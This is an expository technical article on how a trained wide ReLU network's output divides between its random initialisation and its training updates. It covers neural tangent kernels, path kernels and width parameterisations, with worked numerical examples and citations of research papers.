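# Splitting the output of a trained wide ReLU network into its random initialisation and its training-induced change

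## What are the two parts of a trained network's output?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Each weight in the finished network is therefore its random starting value plus the total change made by training. The starting values don't depend on the data, and another random draw would give different ones. This raises the question of how much of the finished network's output comes from the random start and how much from training. The question is hardest for very wide networks, in which each weight can end up almost exactly where it began.

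### A two-layer ReLU network

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It takes a list of numbers x as input, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. In a ReLU neuron (short for rectified linear unit) that function is

ReLU(z) = z if z ≥ 0, and 0 if z < 0.

A ReLU neuron either passes its weighted sum on unchanged or outputs zero. This on or off state at a given input is the neuron's gate. A layer is a group of neurons that all receive the same input, and its width is the number of neurons in it. Without the ReLU's nonlinearity, as Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, any stack of layers reduces to a single affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant). The nonlinearity also causes most of the difficulty in dividing an output into parts.

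The smallest useful example has one hidden layer of m neurons and a single number as output:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_r a_r ReLU(w_r · x), with r running from 1 to m.

Here x has d coordinates, w_r is the vector of d weights going into neuron r, and a_r is the weight on that neuron's output. Du, Poczós and colleagues studied exactly this network in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (2018). In their main setting, each a_r is randomly set to +1 or −1 with equal probability and never changes, so training changes only the w_r. The same simplification applies below. W is the matrix whose rows are the w_r.

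The starting values W_0 come from Gaussian initialisation, which in this example draws every coordinate of every w_r independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each w_r therefore starts with a length of about √d.

In deeper networks the initial variance must be chosen more carefully, because each layer rescales the signal for the next. A ReLU discards the negative half of a symmetric signal, keeping only half of its mean square. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compensates by giving the initial weights a standard deviation of √(2/n), where n is the number of inputs to the neuron. Many earlier networks had used a fixed value such as 0.01. For one network with ten convolutional layers, the paper calculates that this fixed value would shrink the training signal reaching the second layer to about 1/17,000 of its size under the √(2/n)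 rule. In the two-layer formula, the factor 1/√m similarly controls the size of the output. A parameterisation is a full rule for how initial variances, output multipliers and step sizes change with width, and much of what follows depends on which one a network uses.

### From random weights to trained weights

Training needs a measure of misfit, the loss. For N examples, each an input x_i with a target y_i, the squared loss is

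L(W) = ½ Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)².

The gradient of the loss lists how fast L rises as each weight rises. Gradient descent moves the weights the opposite way, by an amount that a positive number η, the learning rate, controls:

W_{t+1} = W_t − η_t ∇L(W_t).

For neuron r in the two-layer network, the gradient is

(1/√m) Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i) a_r x_i · [1 if neuron r is on at x_i, otherwise 0].

Each example contributes its error times the sign a_r times its input to the update of neuron r's weights. Examples on which the neuron is off contribute nothing. The update again includes the factor 1/√m, so each neuron's weights change less in a wider network.

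Now add up all the steps from the first to the last. The intermediate weights cancel, which leaves

W_T = W_0 + ΔW, where ΔW = −Σ_t η_t ∇L(W_t).

The final weights equal the initial weights plus ΔW, the sum of all the training steps. This is exact for any width and any data, however well training went. It also holds with momentum, which mixes earlier gradients into each step, and with Adam, which rescales each weight's step by a running estimate of its gradient's size.

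ΔW depends on the random draw of W_0 as well as on the data, so the split does not fully separate randomness from data. Every gradient in the sum depends on the weights at that step, and so on W_0. The initial weights determine which gates are open at the first step. They also determine the initial errors f(x_i) − y_i, and so how far each output has to move.

### The output before any training

With W = W_0 the network already computes something, the initial function f_0. Take an input x of length 1. Each weighted sum w_r · x is then a standard Gaussian number, and the square of its ReLU averages ½, by the halving that He and colleagues used. The coin toss in a_r gives each term a mean of zero, and the m terms are independent, so their variances add:

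variance of f_0(x) = (1/m) · m · ½ = ½.

The network's untrained output at x is a random number of typical size 0.7, whether the network has a hundred neurons or a million. Without the factor 1/√m in front, that size would grow like √m. If the factor were 1/m, the size would shrink like 1/√m, and a very wide network would start out as almost the zero function. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) identifies this stronger downscaling as the essential step towards wide networks whose hidden layers change substantially in training.

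By the central limit theorem, f_0(x) is close to Gaussian in a wide network because it is a sum of many independent terms, none of them large. It approaches the Gaussian quickly as the number of neurons m grows. Its excess kurtosis, a standard measure of how far a distribution's tails depart from the Gaussian, is 3/m, or 0.003 at a thousand neurons.

f_0 is a random function and not merely a random number, because the same weights serve every input. For two inputs of length 1 at an angle θ, the covariance of the two outputs is

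(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / 2π.

At θ = 0 the covariance equals the variance, ½. It falls to about 0.16 at a right angle, a correlation of roughly 0.32, and to zero for opposite inputs. Nearby inputs therefore get similar values, and f_0 is a random function that varies gently with its input. In the limit of infinite width, its values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, so f_0 is a Gaussian process.

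Radford Neal gave this argument for one hidden layer in the 1990s. Hanin (2021), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, proved the result for any fixed depth, most common nonlinearities, and weights that need not be Gaussian. In deeper networks, neurons in a later layer all receive the same random activations, so they are not independent of one another. Hanin handles this by first holding the earlier layer's activations fixed. Each weighted sum in the next layer is then a sum of independent terms, so it is nearly Gaussian. The sums still share a variance, which is an average over all the neurons in the earlier layer and approaches a fixed number as that layer widens.

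*Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (Giovagnini, Kotitsas and Romito, 2026) bounds the distance between a finite-width network and its infinite-width limit. For networks with Gaussian biases (constants added to each weighted sum), the distance is at most a constant times the sum of 1/√width over the hidden layers. The theorem requires a smooth, bounded nonlinearity, so it does not cover ReLU.

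### Small movements and a large change

Before training, f_0(x_i) is unrelated to the target y_i. To fit the example, the output at x_i must change by y_i − f_0(x_i), an amount that does not shrink as the network gets wider. Yet the weights may hardly move. Du and colleagues proved that in a sufficiently wide two-layer network, the training error falls to zero while each w_r moves at most a distance proportional to 1/√m. Their theorem requires a very large width, with m growing like the sixth power of the number of examples. But in their experiments with 1,000 random inputs and random targets, the largest distance that any neuron moved from its start also shrank as the width increased.

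One step on one example is enough to see how this can happen. Suppose m = 10,000, d = 100, the input has length 1, the output is too high by 1, and the learning rate is 2. By the gradient formula, each neuron that is on at x moves its weight vector by 2/√10,000 = 0.02. The vector's own length is about 10, so it has moved by 0.2 per cent. About 5,000 neurons are on, and each changes its term in the sum by 0.02. Together that makes 100, and after division by √m = 100 the output has dropped by 1. The error is gone. (A few neurons close to their threshold switch off on the way, fewer than one in a hundred, which spoils the arithmetic only slightly.)

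The initial terms are each far larger than 0.02, but their signs are random, so they mostly cancel, and 10,000 of them add up to about 70. All 5,000 changes push the output the same way, because the gradient for neuron r contains a_r, the output formula multiplies by a_r again, and a_r² is always 1. According to Simon and colleagues, researchers who first trained networks in the infinite-width limit were surprised to find that negligible changes in the weights and hidden layers added up to a substantial change in the output. This kind of training later became known as lazy training, and its standard mathematical tool is the neural tangent kernel.

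### Three meanings of "the initial term dominates"

In the example just given, whether the random initialisation dominates the trained network depends on which of three places one looks at. People who discuss wide networks do not always say which one they mean.

One comparison is between the weights themselves, ΔW and W_0. In the example, W_0 is larger by a factor of about 500. For the square matrices of deeper networks, whether the weights "don't move" depends on the norm used to measure them. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, while the spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) compares the two for a hidden layer of width n, under a parameterisation that keeps the hidden layers changing at every width. Initial entries have size about 1/√n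 and update entries only about 1/n, so as n grows the update becomes negligible next to W_0 in the Frobenius norm. But both matrices have a spectral norm of order 1, because the strength of the random matrix is spread over all n directions, while that of the update is concentrated in the few directions along which the data arrive.

The two parts can also be compared in the hidden activations, by measuring how far the hidden neurons' response to a given input has moved from its value before training. In the example, each weighted sum w_r · x shifts by at most 0.02 from a typical size of 1, so the initial term dominates here too, but this is not always the case. Yang and colleagues trained three-layer ReLU networks of widths from 16 to 4,096 on 200 images of aeroplanes and cars, under two parameterisations. The relative change in the second hidden layer's activations fell like 1/√n under the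 parameterisation usual in neural tangent kernel theory. It stayed roughly constant at all widths under the other, known as maximal update parameterisation, although the relative change in that layer's weights, in Frobenius norm, still fell. A wide network can therefore keep nearly all of its initial weights, as measured by the Frobenius norm, and still have quite different hidden activations after training.

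The last comparison is in the output, between f_0(x) and the change f_T(x) − f_0(x), where f_T is the function after training. In the example, at an input the network trained on, the change is as large as the error it had to remove, at any width, even though the random initialisation dominates both the weights and the hidden layer. At other inputs, the output need not change by any particular amount, so the balance can be quite different. Any claim about which part dominates the output must therefore specify the input.

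Subtracting f_0 is also only one way to divide the output. The trained weights are the sum of W_0 and ΔW, but the network's output with these weights is not the sum of its outputs with W_0 alone and with ΔW alone. Any division of the output between W_0 and ΔW therefore has to specify how to treat the gates.

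## How can a nonlinear output be divided between initial weights and updates?

The output of a network with four neurons and a single number as input can be divided by hand. With m = 4, the two-layer formula becomes f(x) = ½ Σ_r a_r ReLU(w_r x). The output weights are fixed at a = (1, −1, 1, −1), and the initial input weights are w = (0.8, 0.5, −0.3, −1.1). The only training example is x = 1 with target 1. The loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 1.

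At x = 1 the first two neurons are on and the other two are off, so the untrained output is ½(0.8 − 0.5) = 0.15. This is 0.85 too low, and the first step moves the weight of each neuron that is on by ½ · 0.85 = 0.425. The first weight rises to 1.225 because its neuron adds to the output, and the second falls to 0.075 because its neuron subtracts from it. The output is now 0.575. The next step moves the same two weights by 0.2125, to 1.4375 and −0.1375. This switches the second neuron off, and the output becomes ½ · 1.4375 = 0.71875.

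The accumulated update ΔW is (0.6375, −0.6375, 0, 0). The initial weights and ΔW sum to the trained weights, but their separate outputs do not sum to the trained output. At x = 1, a network with only the initial weights outputs 0.15, and a network with only ΔW as its weights outputs 0.31875. The sum is 0.46875, which is 0.25 less than the trained output. All of the difference comes from the second neuron, because ReLU(0.5) + ReLU(−0.6375) is 0.5, but ReLU(0.5 − 0.6375) is 0.

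### Three ways to split the output

The simplest remedy is to ignore the weights and compare the network's output before and after training. This is the function split:

f_T(x) = f_0(x) + [f_T(x) − f_0(x)].

This split is exact for every network and every optimiser, because it only adds and subtracts the same number. In the example, the two parts are 0.15 and 0.56875. Its weakness is that the second part depends on the initial weights as well as the updates, because it is the difference between two complete network outputs and the initial weights appear in both.

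The fixed-gate split works with the weights directly. Write g_r(x) for the gate of neuron r in the trained network at input x, with 1 for on and 0 for off. With these gates held fixed, the output is linear in the input weights, and the sum W_0 + ΔW separates:

f_T(x) = (1/√m) Σ_r a_r g_r(x) (w_{r,0} · x) + (1/√m) Σ_r a_r g_r(x) (Δw_r · x).

This split is also exact. In the example, only the first neuron is active at the end of training, so the split is ½ · 0.8 + ½ · 0.6375 = 0.40 + 0.31875.

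For the linearised split, one takes the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at initialisation, and assumes that the output keeps changing at that rate all the way:

f_lin(x) = f_0(x) + ∇f_0(x) · ΔW.

When only the input weights train, the linearised split amounts to using the trained weights with the initial gates. In the example, both initially open neurons are treated as staying open, and the result is 0.15 + 0.6375 = 0.7875. This is 0.06875 above the true output, because the linearisation gives the second neuron an output of −0.1375 when its actual output is zero. The linearised split is exact at x if every neuron has the same gate at the end of training as at the start, and otherwise it is an approximation.

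*Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent* (2020) uses a network with its gates frozen at initialisation in a proof. The inputs are single numbers, and the frozen network equals the real one on inputs bounded away from zero, as long as the weights stay close enough to their starting values.

The choice of split can change which part is larger. The table shows the four-neuron network after its two training steps, at the training input and at x = −1, which it was not trained on. Each cell lists the initial part first.

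| Split | At x = 1 | At x = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Function | 0.15 + 0.56875 = 0.71875 | −0.40 − 0.06875 = −0.46875 |
| Fixed-gate | 0.40 + 0.31875 = 0.71875 | −0.15 − 0.31875 = −0.46875 |
| Linearised | 0.15 + 0.6375 = 0.7875 | −0.40 + 0 = −0.40 |

At the training input, the update is the larger part under the function split and the smaller part under the fixed-gate split. At x = −1, the reverse is true. Both splits are arithmetically correct, but they treat the second neuron differently because its gate flipped at both inputs. At x = −1, this neuron was off before training and on afterwards. The untrained network did not pass on the neuron's initial weighted sum of −0.5, but the fixed-gate split includes it in the initial part because the gate is open after training. The initial part of a fixed-gate split is therefore not the initial function, since training determines which initial weights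 it includes.

The two initial parts differ by a sum over only the flipped neurons, each contributing its output weight times its initial weighted sum, divided by √m. A neuron can flip only if training moves its weighted sum by at least the sum's initial distance from zero. In very wide networks in the lazy regime, each weighted sum moves so little that few gates flip, and the three splits nearly agree if only the input weights are trained. The splits disagree more in narrow networks, at large learning rates, and in wide networks whose hidden layers change.

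### Cross terms when every layer trains

Most networks also train their output weights. Each a_r then becomes a_{r,0} + Δa_r, and with the final gates held fixed the output expands into four sums. Inside each sum, neuron r contributes one of these products, times its gate g_r(x) and the factor 1/√m:

- a_{r,0} (w_{r,0} · x), initial weights in both layers
- a_{r,0} (Δw_r · x), a learned change in the input weights, read out by the initial output weights
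- Δa_r (w_{r,0} · x), a learned readout of the initial neurons
- Δa_r (Δw_r · x), updates in both layers

Suppose the four-neuron network takes its first step again, this time with both layers training. The output weights of the two open neurons move to 1.34 and −0.7875, and the input weights move to 1.225 and 0.075 as before. The output is then 0.791, and the four terms, in the order of the list, are 0.150, 0.425, 0.189 and 0.027. The linearised split keeps the first three terms and omits the last, so it now has an error even though no gate has flipped.

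The third term depends on both initialisation and training. For a neuron whose gate has not flipped, it equals Δa_r ReLU(w_{r,0} · x). The ReLU part is a random feature, a fixed function of the input set by the initial draw, and the coefficient Δa_r comes from training. If only the output weights are trained, everything the network learns is in this term, and with enough neurons the network can still fit its training data. Calling the term "initial" would therefore imply that this network had learned nothing. A different random draw would supply different features, though, and calling the term "learned" would hide that. The term vanishes if either the initial input weights or Δa are set to zero, so it cannot be attributed wholly to initialisation or to training. Half could be assigned to each by convention, but no property of the network makes that convention better than another.

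Depth multiplies the problem. In a network with L layers of weights, an input reaches the output along many paths, each passing through one neuron per hidden layer. *GLAI* (2025) writes the output of a ReLU network as a sum over these paths. A path contributes only if all its neurons are on, and its weight is the product of the L weights along it. In matrix form, with D_l a diagonal matrix that holds the final gates of layer l (ones for on, zeros for off), the output without biases is

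f_T(x) = W_L D_{L−1} W_{L−1} ⋯ D_1 W_1 x.

Replacing each W_l by its initial value plus its update produces 2^L terms. One contains only initial weights, one contains only updates, and the rest are mixed. A network with ten weight layers has 1,024 terms, of which 1,022 are mixed, so a claim about the size of "the initial term" covers only about a thousandth of the terms. Resetting one trained layer to its initial values, a common experiment, removes half the terms and may also change the gates.

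With the initial gates in place of the final ones, the same expansion shows that the linearisation keeps only the purely initial term and the L terms that contain exactly one update. A quadratic approximation would add the terms with two updates, and so on up to L. *Taylorized Training* (2020) trained linear, quadratic, cubic and quartic approximations of a four-layer convolutional network (a type used for images) from the same initialisation as the full network. It used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. The linear approximation made little progress beyond the initial phase of training. Each higher order followed the full network more closely, so the products of several updates mattered in this experiment.

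Nobody wants to list 2^L terms for a deep network, and for many purposes it is enough to look at one layer at a time. Let x_0 be the activations that reach a layer before training, x_T those that reach it afterwards, and Δx the difference. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, write the change in the layer's weighted sums as

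Δh = ΔW x_T + W_0 Δx.

They call the first part the effective update and the second the propagating update. The formula is exact and needs no decision about gates, because Δx is the difference between x before and after training. It also works for convolutional networks and Transformers (the architecture behind language models), where weights typically act linearly on their inputs. For the output layer of the four-neuron network with both layers training, the effective part is 0.216 and the propagating part is 0.425, so in this case the larger share of the learned change passes through the initial values of the output weights.

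ΔW can be divided further, into the updates from individual training steps. *Explaining Deep Learning Representations by Tracing the Training Process* (2021) writes a layer's weights as the sum of contributions from every training step and multiplies each contribution by the activations that reach the layer in the trained network. This gives each gradient update a share of the weighted sum, but every share also includes the effects of training in earlier layers, because training changed the activations those layers produce.

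### Splitting the change step by step

The linearised split uses one gradient, taken before training, for the whole journey from W_0 to W_T. A better approximation is to divide the journey into its actual steps. Write f_t for the function after step t. Then

f_T(x) = f_0(x) + Σ_t [f_t(x) − f_{t−1}(x)], with t running from 1 to T.

This telescoping sum is still exact, since all the intermediate outputs cancel. It becomes useful when each bracket is replaced by a linear approximation based on the weights at that moment. For plain gradient descent this gives

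f_t(x) − f_{t−1}(x) ≈ −η Σ_i K_{t−1}(x, x_i) ℓ′_i.

Here ℓ′_i is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output at example i. For half the squared error, it is the current error f_{t−1}(x_i) − y_i. K_{t−1}(x, x_i) is the current neural tangent kernel (NTK), the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights at x and x_i. It measures how much a step that corrects the output at x_i also moves the output at x. In a two-layer network with only the input weights training, the NTK is x · x_i times the fraction of neurons that are on at both inputs.

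In the four-neuron example, two neurons are on at the start, so the kernel between the training input and itself is 0.5. This gives a predicted output change of 0.5 · 0.85 = 0.425 on the first step, which matches the true change. On the second step, the same kernel gives a predicted change of 0.2125, but the true change is 0.14375 because the second neuron switches off partway through the step. From then on the kernel is 0.25.

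The advantage over a single linearisation is clearest where several layers train. If an open neuron's input weight w and output weight a both grow from 1 to 2, their product grows from 1 to 4, leaving out the factor 1/√m. A linearisation at the start predicts 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Dividing the same change into ten equal steps and recomputing the gradient at each step gives 3.9, and a hundred steps give 3.99. The stepwise calculation recovers most of the product of the two updates, which the single linearisation omits, because each new gradient includes the earlier updates.

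Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, compared the step-by-step approximation with the linearisation around the start on a real network. They trained a three-layer ReLU network of width 200 to tell handwritten 3s from 5s, using 1,000 MNIST images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. Training ran for 5,000 steps with the squared loss, with four random seeds and several optimisers. At points during training, they measured the average absolute difference between the network's output and each approximation on 1,000 test images. With small learning rates, the error of the step-by-step approximation was negligible and orders of magnitude smaller than that of the linearisation. The step-by-step approximation also classified images with visibly the same accuracy as the network, while the linearisation's accuracy differed substantially from the network's later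 in training.

The comparison is fair because both approximations used the weights that the real network had reached. But the network was small and the task easy, and the approximation holds only while each training step is small. AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights), needed a smaller learning rate than plain gradient descent. In a related experiment with unusually large initial weights, Jeffares and colleagues had to cut the learning rate tenfold from the setting they were replicating, and raise it gradually at the start, to keep the approximation accurate. The method also requires computing the gradient for every training and test example at every step, which they think is likely to be prohibitive for extremely large networks.

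*Mode Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar contrast. It reconstructs a network's change in output from directions taken from the network's training path. In a width-64 network, ten such directions, about 5 per cent of those available, gave a nearly exact reconstruction for much of training, but a less accurate one at later checkpoints. Reconstructions frozen at initialisation remained poor. These measurements all used training data, so they do not show how well the method works on new inputs.

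With the squared loss, the step-by-step approximation allows one more division, which Jeffares and colleagues derive. Each step depends on the errors, which are predictions minus targets, so unrolling all the steps gives the output as a weighted sum of the training targets plus a remainder that comes from the initial function. In the four-neuron example, each of the two approximate steps halves the remaining error. The initial function's contribution shrinks from 0.15 to 0.075 and then to 0.0375, while the target's contribution rises to 0.5 and then to 0.75. The total is again 0.7875, but only 0.0375 of it comes from the initial function. Under the function split, f_0 contributes 0.15 however long training lasts, because that split counts the removal of f_0 as part of the learned change. The target's contribution still depends on W_0, through the kernels.

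### The trained network as a kernel machine

If the steps are infinitely small, the step-by-step approximation becomes exact and the sum turns into an integral. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, drew a strong conclusion from this. A kernel machine is a model that stores training examples and predicts by comparing a new input with each of them:

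y = Σ_i c_i K(x, x_i) + b.

K is the kernel, a similarity function, and the c_i and b are learned numbers. Domingos defines the path kernel as the integral of the NTK along the training path, and proves that in the limit of small steps a trained model has the form above, with the path kernel as K and the initial function as b. Each c_i is the negative of the loss derivative at example i, averaged over the path with weights given by the NTK between x and x_i.

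On this reading, a deep network's weights are a superposition of its training examples. Domingos argues that this casts doubt on the common view that deep learning discovers new representations. Instead, the features would be the gradients of a function fixed in advance, and gradient descent would only select among them.

The derivation up to the integral uses only the chain rule and is sound for differentiable models. Calling the result a "kernel machine" is much harder to justify. In an ordinary kernel machine, c_i and b are constants, the same for every query. Here both depend on x, as Domingos acknowledges in a remark. The term b is f_0(x), the entire untrained network, and the c_i depend on x because the proof multiplies and divides by the path kernel to pull it out of the integral. If the NTK between x and x_i is positive for part of training and negative for the rest, the path kernel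 can be zero even though the example's real influence is not, and then no finite c_i exists. *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) describes it as still under discussion whether such models go beyond the class of kernel machines. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) gives a safer form that avoids the division, writing the output as the initial function plus an integral in which the loss derivative stays inside.

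A second difficulty is that real training takes steps of finite size. Domingos assumed small steps and considered this a good approximation in practice. In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) measured significant errors from this assumption and found a way to avoid it. Within each step, they keep the training examples' gradients fixed at their starting values, as the optimiser does, and average the query's gradient along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones.

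In the second step of the four-neuron example, the second neuron's weight falls from 0.075 to −0.1375, so the neuron is active for 6/17 of the way. The averaged kernel is (1 + 6/17)/4, or about 0.338. Multiplying it by the error of 0.425 gives 0.14375, which is the true change in the output, so the kink in the ReLU no longer causes a discrepancy.

The exact result is generally a collection of kernel machines, one for each step. Bell and colleagues can merge them into one if the loss derivatives stay constant during training, as they do for a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss if its log-probabilities are treated as the output. A proper kernel machine also has a constant b, so f_0 must not vary between inputs. They ensure this by starting the final layer at zero, which makes the untrained network give the same output for every input. The random weights in the earlier layers still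 affect everything the network learns.

Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025), in *ExPLAIND*, extended the exact version to AdamW. Their formula consists of the initial function, a sum over training examples and steps, and a separate sum for weight decay. They checked it on a convolutional network, the larger image network ResNet-9 and a small Transformer that learned addition modulo 113. When they averaged the gradient over 100 points along each step, the formula reproduced every classification decision of all three networks. With ten points it matched only 75 per cent of the Transformer's decisions, so the gradient there must vary considerably within single steps. They also simulated one training step at each of 37 saved checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion weights. The average change in loss was −6.05 × 10⁻⁴, and the formula reproduced it with an average error of about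 4.5 × 10⁻⁸.

An exact decomposition like this does not show what would have happened if a given example had been left out of training, because leaving it out changes the later weights and, with them, the contributions of all the other examples. When Eichin and colleagues used their scores to predict the effect of training on different subsets of the data, the scores did about as well as an older approximate method, but none of the methods they tried did well.

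The main objection to Domingos's claim about representations rests on the same dependence on the path. In a standard kernel method, one chooses the kernel before seeing the targets, whereas the path kernel exists only once training is over. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) points out, for a closely related kernel, that the learning algorithm, the training set and the training time determine the path. Domingos is right that the function whose gradients serve as features is fixed in advance, but the weights at which one evaluates those gradients are not. If a network's hidden layers come to respond to new patterns in the data, its gradients change too, and the path kernel includes that change. Because the formula holds whether or not a network learns features, it cannot show that networks never learn them.

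Guo and colleagues agree with Domingos that gradient descent selects from a space that the architecture fixes, but they say the selected features evolve and depend on the data. They also note that the best networks clearly outperform kernels fixed at random initialisation. Their theorems cover the average output under random mini-batches for several common optimisers, with an error proportional to the learning rate. The theorems do not cover ReLU networks, because they assume a smoothness that ReLU lacks.

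## How does the size of each part change with width?

In the two-layer network, the factor 1/√m in front of the sum sets the size of the initial function, the distance each neuron has to move and the effect of those movements on the output. A different factor changes the balance. Write it as m^(−s), with s left open:

f(x) = m^(−s) Σ_r a_r ReLU(w_r · x).

As before, x has length 1, the signs a_r are fixed and only the w_r train, on half the squared error.

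### One exponent for the two-layer network

Before training, the m random terms add up to about √m, so the initial function f_0 is of order m^(1/2 − s). (A quantity "of order 1" neither grows nor shrinks with width.)

A gradient step on x moves each open neuron's weights by order m^(−s) times the learning rate η times the error. All these movements change the output in the same direction, because the sign a_r appears once in the gradient and again in the output, and so cancels. About m/2 neurons are open, so the output changes by order m · m^(−s) · η m^(−s) = η m^(1 − 2s). Removing an error of order 1 in a number of steps that doesn't grow with width therefore requires η of order m^(2s − 1). Each open neuron's weights then move by order m^(2s − 1) · m^(−s) = m^(s − 1).

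When s = ½, f_0 is of order 1 and each neuron moves by order 1/√m, as found earlier. The initial part of the hidden activations is larger than the learned part by a factor of order √m, while the two parts of the output are comparable. When s = 1, the learning rate grows like m, f_0 shrinks like 1/√m and each neuron moves by order 1. The initial and learned parts are then comparable in the hidden layer, and the learned part dominates the output.

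The size of f_0 times the movement of a neuron is m^(1/2 − s) · m^(s − 1) = 1/√m for every s. A very wide network of this kind can therefore have an initial function of order 1 or neurons that move by order 1, but not both. Pehlevan and Bordelon (2023), in *Lecture Notes on Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Networks*, derive the same trade-off for deeper networks with smooth nonlinearities. They divide the output by an extra factor proportional to n^d, where n is the width. d = 0 is the NTK parameterisation, which matches s = ½ here, and d = ½ is the mean-field parameterisation, which matches s = 1. Only d = ½ lets the hidden layers change by order 1, and the initial output is then of order 1/√n.

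In the earlier example with 10,000 neurons, the factor 1/√m and a learning rate of 2, correcting an error of 1 moved each open neuron's weighted sum by only 0.02. With the factor 1/m and a learning rate of 20,000, f_0 is about 0.007. If the target is 1, the first step moves each open neuron's weighted sum by about 2, more than its typical starting size. Half of the open neurons add to the output, and their sums rise. The other half subtract from it, and their sums fall so far that about 95 per cent of these neurons switch off. The network's output rises by about 0.70 instead of 1, because once a neuron has switched off, its own output can't fall any further.

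The two splits now give different sizes for the initial part. The function split gives f_0, which is about 0.007 and shrinks as the network widens. The fixed-gate split gives about 0.17, a quarter of the new output, at any large width. This is because the step turned off most of the neurons whose initial weights lowered the output and left on those whose initial weights raised it, so the initial terms of the neurons still on no longer cancel.

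### Random sums and aligned sums

These exponents differ because a sum of n terms grows like √n when the terms have unrelated signs and like n when they share a sign. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (Everett, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) explains that initial weights can only produce the smaller sum on the first pass, because they are independent of the data. Updates can produce the larger sum because they are computed from the data.

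The same happens with matrices. Take a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of independent Gaussian entries with mean 0 and variance 1/4,096. A typical entry has magnitude about 1/64, and the Frobenius norm is about √4,096 = 64. Multiplying a fixed vector of length 1 by this matrix gives a vector of length about 1.

We now add an update uvᵀ to the random matrix, where u and v are vectors of length 1. The update has rank one, so its output depends only on the input's component along v. Its Frobenius norm is 1 and a typical entry is only 1/4,096. Adding it raises the matrix's Frobenius norm from 64 to about 64.008. But when the input is v, the update outputs u, which has length 1, so it contributes as much as the random matrix does. On an unrelated random input of length 1, it contributes only about 1/64.

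Gradient updates have this form. Yang and colleagues point out that the update from one example is the gradient at the layer's output times the transpose of the layer's input, so v points exactly along the example's activations entering the layer. The update's effect on a second example depends on how much the two examples' activations overlap. This overlap is often large in ReLU networks because activations are never negative. The covariance formula for f_0 gives a cosine of about 0.32 between first-layer activations even for two inputs at a right angle. An update made for one of them therefore has about a third of its full effect on the other, at any large width.

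An alignment exponent expresses this as a power of the width n. The typical size of an output entry, divided by the product of the typical sizes of a matrix entry and an input entry, equals n raised to this exponent. In the example, input and output entries are both about 1/64. For the random matrix, the ratio is 64, or 4,096^(1/2), so the exponent is ½. For the update acting on v, the ratio is 4,096, so the exponent is 1.

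### Deep networks and their parameterisations

In a deep network, the change in a layer's weighted sums is again ΔW x_t + W_0 Δx, where x_t is the layer's input activations at step t. Haas and colleagues call the first term's alignment exponent p and the second's q. Infinite-width theory predicts p = 1 in every layer that takes in n activations, because updates align with the data. It predicts q = ½ in the hidden layers but q = 1 in the output layer.

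The difference in q comes from the shape of the matrices. By a standard result that Yang and colleagues use, a Gaussian matrix whose entries have standard deviation σ has a spectral norm of about σ(√inputs + √outputs), but it stretches a typical vector by σ√outputs. For a square matrix, the spectral norm is twice the typical stretch, so even the best-aligned Δx gains only a factor of 2, which can't change an exponent. For a layer with n inputs and one output, the possible gain is about √n. Training moves Δx towards the best-aligned direction because the gradient that reaches the last hidden layer is proportional to the output weights, so those weights enter twice, as a_r does in the shallow network.

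The alignment in the output layer also explains the trade-off between the size of f_0 and the change in the hidden layers. Suppose the last hidden layer's activations change by order 1. Then W_0 Δx in the output layer is an aligned sum of n terms, each about as large as an initial output weight, so those weights must be of order 1/n or smaller for the output to stay bounded. The initial function f_0 is a random sum of n terms of about the same size, so it is at most of order 1/√n.

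Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, proved a general version for all parameterisations that set initialisation variances, multipliers and learning rates as powers of the width. If training is stable and changes the output, the infinite-width limit either learns features or follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both. In every feature-learning limit, the network's output is zero at initialisation. The theorem assumes a smoother nonlinearity than ReLU and a number of training steps that stays fixed as width grows.

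The table applies these rules to four common parameterisations, trained by plain gradient descent on the squared error. In the standard parameterisation, the learning rate is the largest that keeps the output bounded. In each pair, the first value is for the hidden layers and the second is for the output layer. The lower rows show how each quantity scales with width after a few steps on one example, leaving out constants.

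| | Standard | NTK | Mean-field | Maximal update (muP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial variance | 1/n, 1/n | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1/n, 1/n |
| Multiplier | 1, 1 | 1/√n, 1/√n | 1/√n, 1/n | 1, 1/√n |
| Learning rate | 1/n | 1 | n | 1 |
| Hidden-layer ΔW relative to W_0 (Frobenius) | 1/n | 1/n | 1/√n | 1/√n |
| Change in hidden activations | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1 | 1 |
| Initial output f_0 | 1 | 1 | 1/√n | 1/√n |
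| Learned change in output | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

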